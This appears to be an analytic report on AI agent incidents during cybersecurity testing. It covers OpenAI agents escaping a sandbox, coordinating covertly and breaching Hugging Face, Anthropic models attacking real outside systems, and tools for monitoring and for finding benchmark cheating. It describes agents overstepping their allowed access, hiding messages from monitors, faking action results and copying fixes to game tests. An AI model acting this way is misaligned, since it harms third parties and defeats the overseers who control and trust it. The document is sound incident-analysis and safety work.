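OpenAI tried to keep the agents off the internet by letting them connect only to a package server. This would work only if the server did nothing but deliver packages. The server had flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents used them to make it contact other sites for them. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, so it went through the package server instead. Checking the agents' own connections would not have revealed the problem, because they were allowed to connect to that server.

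The agents also shared a login that let them store files on the server. They could therefore leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw, although OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

A separate limit on which sites the server could contact might have stopped the agents, even if the person who set it didn't know about the flaws. OpenAI now bans high-risk tests from reaching the internet through another system, and enforces network limits in two independent places. Patching the known flaws would have been a weaker defence, because there were several. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight. A list of approved sites also has gaps, because some sites that distribute packages let anyone upload files.

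### The signals and what people did about them

OpenAI doesn't explain how its detectors worked, so the types of detection below are inferences from what set them off.

| Date | Signal | Type of detection | Who saw it and how they interpreted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the shared notes, and there was forbidden internet access | Specification-based, by people who noticed a broken rule | An internal OpenAI team, whose interpretation OpenAI doesn't give | OpenAI reports no pause |
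| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a search for services running on other computers | Probably a signature or a fixed threshold | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to swap notes and reach other systems | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package server went down | Probably specification-based, because the server was supposed to be available | Responders found that an intruder had gained full control of the server, and treated this as a security breach | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
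| By 13 July | Hugging Face's detectors flagged several related events | Anomaly-based | Hugging Face's security team saw an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | It cut off their access and published a disclosure on 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | None | OpenAI read it as a customer whose data might be at risk | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Anomaly-based | OpenAI's responders traced it to ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face | They began stopping the tests that day |
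| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face login keys among files the agents had stored | Signature-based, by matching the keys | Both companies realised that they might be investigating the same attack | OpenAI published its role on 21 July |

Agents began leaving notes while working on broken tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to reach them through the package server and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking others to upload a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, partly with the help of these notes.

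Also on 26 May, agents in a different training run, which had limited internet access, used keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online to create pages on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but it was a similar misuse of Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks earlier.

The decision on 27 June is hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't explain it. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the company for leaving out its employees' reasoning. They may have seen the port sweep as part of the task, since ExploitGym asks models to hack. A written rule that agents may attack only their assigned target would have made clear which attacks were allowed. Agents had gained administrator control of the package server the day before the alert, and they kept using it for another week, until their heavy traffic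 brought it down.

OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The responders removed the shared login from new tests and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control. They also rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the notes. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

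The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. By that afternoon they had a new message board and were writing their messages in the names of folders, which a search for the old kind of note would have missed.

The repairs had also left the model unchanged. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that the model had increasingly probed the systems around it, sometimes earning rewards for doing so. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw even the break-in mainly as a security issue. By late August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company had concluded that the break-in was as much an alignment failure as a security failure.

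### What the agents did

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some refused, but more than 90% of the agents already active on the board took part, often after acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

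The agents used exposed login keys and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its servers and download four private collections of code. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents wanted the test solutions. But METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automatic scorer, which they believed would check whether they had obtained the answers honestly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

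### How Hugging Face found the attack

Hugging Face feeds security records from its systems into an anomaly-detection pipeline. A language model then separates likely attacks from harmless anomalies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the break-in to the correlation of several signals.

Combining signals can reduce the false-alarm problem that Axelsson described. Suppose one server in 10,000 is under attack, and a detector flags 80% of attacked servers and 1% of healthy ones. A server it flags has only a 0.8% chance of being under attack. If three such detectors make independent errors and all flag the same server, the chance rises to 98%. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because one faulty software update can set off all three.

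The pipeline did not catch the attack immediately. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later, longer account, says several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised the alerts' priority as they should have. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

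Hugging Face stopped the agents within about two and a half days of the first breach, without knowing whose they were. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before learning that OpenAI was responsible.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first sent them to leading AI models hosted by other companies, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. METR's team had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off the filters for the team.

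Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen login keys inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

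### How OpenAI made the connection

Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack, it asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, and it concerned a different attack, in which agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

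While investigating that attack, OpenAI found Hugging Face login keys and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI's statement on 21 July said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the connection to the Hugging Face break-in. The case prompted Anthropic to review its stored transcripts.

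Measured from the note of 12 May, the undetected period lasted about two weeks if it ended when the internal team noticed, 46 days if it ended when the on-call staff investigated the port sweep, or 69 days if it ended when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The AI Incident Database entry gives the date as 11 July, when the agents first breached Hugging Face, so it omits the previous two months.

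### Whether detection failed

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Missed signs call for better detectors, but a company that sees a sign and carries on needs rules about what to do next.

Detection failed from 8 to 13 July. Hundreds of agents were coordinating an attack, and OpenAI reports no alert from that period that led anyone to investigate. The company already used AI monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. This may not have been an oversight. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. According to the report, executives replied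 that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time.

Before 8 July, the main problem was OpenAI's response to the warning signs. The port-sweep alert led staff to the right test, the package server and the message board, but they let the run continue. Although OpenAI had an incident response plan, it is only now defining which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake.

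The poor response before 8 July probably contributed to the missed detection afterwards. The people leading the repairs were looking for a software flaw, and they fixed the one they found. If they had understood that agents were using the server to cooperate, they would have had a reason to watch the new server for the same behavior.

This account relies mostly on OpenAI's description of its decisions. The company excluded its safeguards and response from the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the official start, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. METR's findings are therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why nobody stopped them.

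### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have caught the activity. It gives four pieces of evidence, some stronger than others.

The filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, but this is weak evidence because the test requires hacking. OpenAI turned the filters off because they would have blocked honest attempts too. A useful detector here has to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anyone else.

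OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. In preliminary experiments, this could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one agent's note had been enough to start the main message board.

A third safeguard, called auto-review, has another model check risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This is better evidence, because the reviewer can stop a single action without recognising the agent's whole plan.

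OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents openly described what they were doing as unauthorised. But OpenAI developed its current monitoring after the incident, and had used what it learned to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. The result shows that the monitors can detect a failure OpenAI has already studied, which is easier than detecting a new one. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

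Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had faked the result of an action. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, so the two findings may concern different records. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents did not try to disguise their reasoning. METR warns that it could have missed better fakes, partly because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material.

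### Rules for what an alert must trigger

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody responds.

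This rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the port sweep was real. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. Its planned list of behaviours that staff must escalate includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the on-call staff had found both.

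A faster pause would also have limited the damage on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen access to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If staff had received the alert within 30 minutes and taken another 30 to decide, they would have paused the tests by 13:03.

Some harmless tests will stop too. If the monitors often raise severe alerts that staff can't resolve in half an hour, researchers will lose a lot of time and may press for a higher threshold. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often this happens.

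A pause also needs a rule for ending it. OpenAI stopped some tests in early July, but it restarted them after fixing the server, without finding out why agents had been using it to cooperate. The company says its new procedures will specify who can approve a restart. That person will also need evidence about the model's behaviour, for example from a closely watched trial with a few agents, because fixing a server doesn't establish whether the agents will look for another way out.

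## How Anthropic found four incidents in stored transcripts

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic already had transcripts of break-ins by its own Claude models, but nobody at the company knew the break-ins had happened. The models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The oldest of these transcripts had been stored for about six months. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search its stored transcripts and a rough idea of what to look for.

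### The first search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July. Staff looked for tests in which Claude had reached the internet when it should not have been able to. They found possible cases that day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. The next day they identified three incidents, which accounted for six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed.

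Bilge and Dumitraș had applied the same logic to antivirus data, but Anthropic used a much looser signature. It searched for the result, unexpected internet access, rather than the exact method OpenAI's agents had used. Those agents had escaped by exploiting unknown flaws in a package server, whereas the Claude models used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, so a search for the exact method would have missed all three incidents.

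Anthropic was unlikely to hear about the incidents from anyone else. The three incidents had affected three outside organisations, and the two that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic's own monitoring was also limited. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had built up its monitoring of internal agents but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Monitoring was weakest for tests run with outside partners.

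### The transcripts that the first search missed

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents, when staff found a set that the July search had missed. The tests in this set had also had internet access, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

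The signature could have caught this incident, but nobody had applied it to the right records. Staff discovered the omission only because they had to assemble a complete collection for an outsider.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

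The four incidents involved seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts was part of an incident. Axelsson's base-rate formula predicts this kind of ratio when the target is so rare. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts, so the search was feasible only because an AI model could read them. If Claude had wrongly escalated one harmless transcript in 10,000, staff would have had about 920 to check. Anthropic doesn't say how many they did check.

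The wide search found all four incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but its designers already knew about them. The search also covered only one kind of failure. If a model had deceived its testers inside a properly sealed environment, the transcript might have contained no web address, and the first stage would then have discarded it.

Other organisations searched their records too. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

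### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Anthropic gives only the months in which the incidents began, so the undetected periods are ranges. The January incident went unnoticed for 182 to 242 days, until August. The earliest of the other three began in April, and Anthropic recognised it on 24 July, 85 to 114 days later. One model gave June 2026 as the current date in its reasoning, which suggests that its incident went unnoticed for three to eight weeks.

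In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it within an hour, long before Anthropic found the incident. The removal protected other users, but PyPI's operators had no way of knowing that the package came from a test that was supposed to be offline, and the removal did not prompt anyone at Anthropic to investigate.

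### What the four models did

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers. Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, which was false, and did not tell them which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic had turned off the usual hacking safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each run took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

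| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and its command to abandon the task failed | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
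| An internal research model | The test shut down its target after 24 hours | Broke into one unrelated system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software registry | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |

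Three of the four models strayed after failing to reach or solve their assigned target. The version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. When Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, the model always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task can be solved before they run it.

### Two diagnoses in six weeks

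On 30 July, six days after finding the first three incidents, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this, "arguably reasonably", because it had told them there was no internet. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company.

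By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two possible alignment problems. Those two problems became the main finding of its full assessment on 9 September. The first was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second was *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could hurt someone. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

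Much of the change came from *resampling*. Researchers cut off a stored transcript at a chosen point, edit the evidence the model sees, and have the model continue from there many times. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, then signs that the target is real should make it attack less often.

Researchers added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. This raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. It abandoned its planned upload only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

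A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction.

Resampling also showed that the most hopeful result in Anthropic's July account was lucky. In that one run, the research model had backed off after recognising a real company, and Anthropic treated this as a possible sign of progress. When researchers restarted the model from the point of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop.

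A diagnosis that covered only false beliefs about simulation would have missed the problem with Opus 4.7, which identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Further proof that the company was real only reduced the share of replays in which the model continued to interact with the company's site from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

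Some of the other evidence for bias is weaker. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run by itself, and they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as such. But the fresh copies weren't shown the rest of the run, presumably including Anthropic's false assurance that there was no internet. A reasonable reader who trusted that assurance would also have discounted some of the evidence. Resampling is more convincing because it keeps the context and changes one thing. It is still limited, since the edited transcripts already contain the model's earlier misbehaviour and AI graders scored most of the results.

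A separate incident supports the September diagnosis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had tested Mythos 5 with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had enabled internet access deliberately, so a misconfiguration can't explain the behaviour.

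AISI's researchers then rebuilt the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

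The July diagnosis was more incomplete than false. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed. But fixes based on that diagnosis would have been incomplete too. Sealed environments and clearer prompts would have addressed everything in the July account without changing the models, much as rebuilding the package server did not change OpenAI's agents.

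First impressions can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it was. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have looked further into worrying behaviour by AI models, they have mostly found benign explanations. Delaying publication until the cause is certain would be a poor remedy, because Anthropic could not have started its own search on 23 July if OpenAI had waited. A company can immediately publish what a model did and present the cause as a guess. The facts may need correcting too. The day after its September assessment, Anthropic revised how long the package had been online and how many systems the research model had entered.

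### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents to see what they would have done. None of these monitors had been applied to the incidents as they happened. The table gives the share of actions or turns that each monitor flagged or blocked, where Anthropic reports it.

| Monitor | Designed with hindsight? | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
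|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitor that blocks sandbox escapes | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | No | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier | No | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Partly | About 1% | About 50% | Caught, with help from the model's own reasoning |

The live monitor has the best result, but it provides little evidence about unknown failures because Anthropic built it after the incidents to stop models from probing their sandboxes or unexpectedly reaching the internet. Anthropic says that it catches these behaviours "reliably" but gives no false-alarm rate. The monitoring that OpenAI developed after the Hugging Face attack also provides little evidence about unknown failures.

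The cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. They would have ended each run within its first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), well before anything went wrong. But like OpenAI's filters on ExploitGym, they would have stopped legitimate runs too.

The auto-mode classifier is a fairer test because Anthropic designed it for dangerous actions in general. It comes with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and checks each risky action before the agent carries it out. It would have blocked most of what Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did, but only 7% of the research model's actions. This may be because those actions looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow.

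A blocked agent also keeps running. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a variation and was blocked again. The research model rarely tried again after a block, but it was blocked so rarely that it could have done a lot of damage before then.

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact, mainly to catch sabotage. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents this way since at least April, but tested a newer version from August. This version flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was fake and no harm was being done. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%.

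Flagging one per cent of the actions in a run of nearly 1,900 still produces about 19 flags. Whether 19 flags would attract attention depends on how many an ordinary run produces, and Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the monitor caught the research model only when the model's reasoning identified the harm. Its actions and their results did not trigger the monitor. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms. The wide search of stored transcripts may have missed incidents in a similar way, since Claude also reviewed those transcripts, although it did find the Mythos 5 incident again.

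### Whether the failure was new

Anthropic says that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, but also that they were not a new kind of misalignment. Both can be true if the behaviour was known but its setting and severity were not. Earlier reports on Claude models had described milder cases. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched for login details it was not supposed to look for. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting signs of whether it was real.

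The second statement makes the incidents sound more manageable, because it suggests that existing training methods can fix them. It also makes the missing test harder to excuse. Anthropic had named the failure and published examples of biased reasoning, but it had no signature for the behaviour and was not tracking it closely or measuring it from one training run to the next.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks designed to teach it when to stop. In a typical task, an obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting that. The one warning was faint. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and some weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released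 the version trained without them and now calls this a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice when it released its flattering update because users liked it, despite a vague worry.

A later experiment supports Anthropic's change of mind. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, continued training it with more of these tasks, and scored it for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

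Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so training was probably not rewarding them consistently. The use of simulations for much of the training is a plausible contributor. A model that has learned to expect a simulation will usually be right during training, and may carry that assumption into situations where it is wrong.

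### Rebuilding the incidents in simulation

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to test whether newer models would do the same, with another AI model simulating the environment. In an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

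The newer models clearly improve on Mythos 5 but not on every model before it. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates, at 21% and 22%, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest, at 12%. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order, which depends on details of the setup.

Progress looks steadier in a second group of tasks, which a model can complete only by testing the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart for these tasks shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in all the replications.

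Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that flawed training tasks can contribute to such attacks.

These percentages don't predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the AI model running each simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users create such conditions. It is also unclear whether the models would behave well on the real internet. In the exercise with no permitted solution, they did serious harm only after saying, correctly, that the environment or at least the people in it were fake, but Mythos 5 had said the same thing when it was on the real internet.

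The improvement is ambiguous for a similar reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognise when someone is testing them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model says it knows it is in one. This is sensible after the four incidents, since a model's claim that it is in a simulation is unreliable.

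### The outside investigation

Nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which chose the experiments and built most of the graders. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation, but withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. The investigation is broader than METR's at OpenAI, which concentrated on about a week of activity. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to trace misbehaviour back to the training that reinforced it and to check whether the developer's planned repairs would address the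 cause. Anthropic's own search for a root cause left both questions open.

By 23 November, METR's list of publications included no findings on the four incidents. It did include other work on Anthropic, which shows how much an outside review depends on the access reviewers get and what they can publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own report to work from. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much more access and could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

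## Comparing groups of agents to find unexpected behaviour

Anthropic knew what to look for in its stored transcripts because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar break-in. A developer without such a hint can ask an AI model to flag anything suspicious, but the model may miss a trick that nobody has described to it.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known bugs in real software. Some agents ran *git log*, which lists the changes in a project's history. The history included the official fix, so the agents could copy it. The researchers showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". After they described the trick, the same model flagged the command immediately. This was a single example, and the first verdict was understandable, since honest programmers use *git log*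 all the time.

The tool Hodoscope finds actions that one group of agents takes much more often than other groups do. A person, not a model, then decides whether those actions are a problem. This is a form of anomaly-based detection. Hodoscope compares different models on the same test, or one model on different tests, whereas Forrest's system-call detector compared a program with its own earlier runs.

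### From transcripts to a map

Hodoscope works in seven steps:

1. It splits each transcript into actions. An action is one tool call and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The summary leaves out the names of files and libraries, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
3. A second model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
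4. A method called t-SNE reduces the embeddings to points on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones close together.
5. For each group, Hodoscope estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map, by placing a smooth bump at every action and averaging the bumps.
6. It subtracts the average density of the other groups and colours the map red where the result is positive.
7. A person clicks on points in the red areas and reads the original actions.

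If there are *K* groups, and f_g(p) is the density of group *g* at point *p*, the difference for group *g* is:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

Suppose three models, A, B and C, have these densities in four parts of the map:

| Part of the map | A | B | C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source files | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Reading the project's history | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.10 |
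| Running the tests | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| Rewriting the tests | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Model A spends most of its time reading source files, but the other models do too, so only its reading of the project's history is shown in red.

Hodoscope can also list actions for a reviewer to read, starting with the one that has the largest difference and then favouring actions that are both distinctive and far from those already listed. Otherwise, a reviewer might read 20 examples of the same trick before reaching a different one.

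### The flaw in Commit0

In the Commit0 benchmark, most of the code is removed from a real software project and an agent has to write it again. OpenHands, which develops open-source coding agents, publicly ranks models on Commit0 and publishes the transcripts. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and noticed that MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of commands involving the project's history. The removed code was still in each project's history, and the model was copying it back. About 17% of its 940 actions exploited the history in this way.

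*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the repair, which gave agents a copy of each project without its history. OpenHands then ran the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Run time before | Run time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
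| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from eight solved tasks to three and took almost four times as long, which is strong evidence that copying had produced most of its score. The other models lost two tasks each. Neubig thinks they had used the history too, but agents often solve different tasks from one run to the next, so chance may explain some of the smaller drops.

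The flaw in Commit0 was unknown, but somebody had reported a similar loophole in SWE-bench in September 2025. Anyone who had turned that report into a signature and searched the Commit0 transcripts for *git log* could have found the flaw without a map.

Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to look for two already documented kinds of cheating. On SWE-bench, they compared a model called iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others. Only 2% of iQuest-Coder-V1's actions used *git log*, but those actions formed a visible cluster. The team also compared GPT-5's behaviour on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, with its behaviour on the solvable original tasks. The map separated several ways of cheating, such as rewriting tests and adding special cases to the code.

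They call these rediscoveries blind, but Zhong and Raghunathan had helped to create ImpossibleBench. The results show that the map reveals known tricks, but they are weaker evidence that someone who had never heard of a trick would recognise it there.

### How much reading it saves

To measure how much reading the method spares reviewers, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the average position of that first case on the reading list.

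| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
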